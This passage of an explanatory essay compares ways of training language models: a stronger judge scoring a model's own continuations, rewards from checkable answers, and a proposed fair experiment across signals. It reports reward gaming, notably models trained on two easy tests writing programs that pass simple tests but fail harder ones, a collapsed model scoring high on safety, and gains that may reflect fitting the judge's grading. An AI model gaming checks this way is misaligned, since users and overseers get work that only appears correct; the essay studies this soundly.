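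*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more capable judge. In its method, Self-Improving Pretraining, a model reads the beginning of a document and writes the next 128 tokens, up to 16 times. A stronger, post-trained model compares these attempts, sometimes along with the original text or its own improved version of that text. The model in training then learns to favour the winner over the loser. In the main experiments, the model in training had 1.4 billion parameters and had already been through ordinary pretraining.

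| Aim of the training | Starting model | More next-token training | Training with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (win rate against the starting model) | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factual accuracy (average score) | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety (average score) | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The model that provided the judgements for quality and factual accuracy also graded many of these tests, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that model's grading. Ordinary benchmarks with fixed answers avoid this problem. Training for quality raised the score on them from 47.6 to 50.8, while more next-token training instead lowered it to 46.8. The improvement is real, but much smaller than the win rate suggests.

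Training for safety did not make the model more factual, or vice versa, so each aim needed its own reward. A single aim is also risky, as one failed variant shows. A model trained on its own text with no judge scored 99.5 for safety because its output had collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, which contained nothing unsafe.

Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, which helps to separate the effect of the judge from that of the rewritten text. When the stronger model rewrote unsafe passages and the new model learned to predict the rewritten text, the safety score rose from 85.2 to 96.7. Adding the judge raised it only to 97.5, but increased the win rate for quality from 1.6 to 32.4 per cent against an opponent with far more training. Next-token loss on better text was therefore almost enough for safety, while judging the model's own writing helped to improve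 quality.

The comparison is unequal because the judge has had its own pretraining and post-training, and comparing 16 attempts in pairs takes 120 judgements for every 128 tokens. Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower, but expect it to be worthwhile when developers run out of new text to predict.

### Answers a program can check

Developers can score some tasks without a reader's opinion or a model of it. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Sounding confident or flattering the reader doesn't raise the reward, and any method that reaches the answer counts, including one that no person has written down. Wins in Go gave AlphaGo the same kind of signal.

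This signal depends heavily on what the model can already do, because training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Training on other signals first can help. Tan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, and it averaged 12 per cent on five hard tests of mathematics and science. When they added a stage before this training, the average rose to 38 per cent. In that stage, the model first learned to predict ordinary text with written reasoning added to it, using next-token loss. It then learned to write reasoning that helped it continue the text, with a judge comparing its continuation with the original.

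A check also covers only what it tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the models learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. In one case, a program passed every test its human judge could think of but only 27 per cent of the full set. The program from the model before this training passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the judge's first test. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward. Kaplan also warns about heavier use of such rewards.

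Much of what people want from a model has no correct answer to check against. No program can confirm that a summary kept what mattered, that advice to a grieving person was kind, or that a forecast for 2040 was sensible. A developer could have a model grade such responses against a list of requirements, but the grades would again depend on a model's judgement, which brings back the problems of reward models.

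### A fair test of the signals

No experiment described here gives each signal the same resources and then tests the resulting models on tasks that favor none of the signals. A fair test would start with four copies of one base model and the same set of prompts. One group of people would write responses to train the first copy with next-token loss, and another group would spend the same number of hours comparing responses to train the second with RLHF. The third copy would train on checkable answers where they exist, and the fourth on more text. Every copy would get the same total computing power, including any used by its reward model or judge. A parallel experiment could compare pretraining with and without Korbak's markers.

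The tests should use neither the training raters nor the reward models. Specialists with plenty of time could check each claim in a response and record how much harm a mistake would do, without knowing which model wrote the response. Other people, working quickly, would say which responses they liked. The researchers would repeat both measurements at several points in training, because Gao's curve means a signal can look excellent early and poor later.

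If the hurried readers preferred the RLHF model but the specialists did not, its advantage would be mostly in presentation. If both groups preferred it, the model would be learning something from people's comparisons that it would not learn from responses people wrote in the same number of hours. If the model trained on written responses did as well as the RLHF model, developers could get most of the benefit of human judgement from next-token loss by paying people to write better text.
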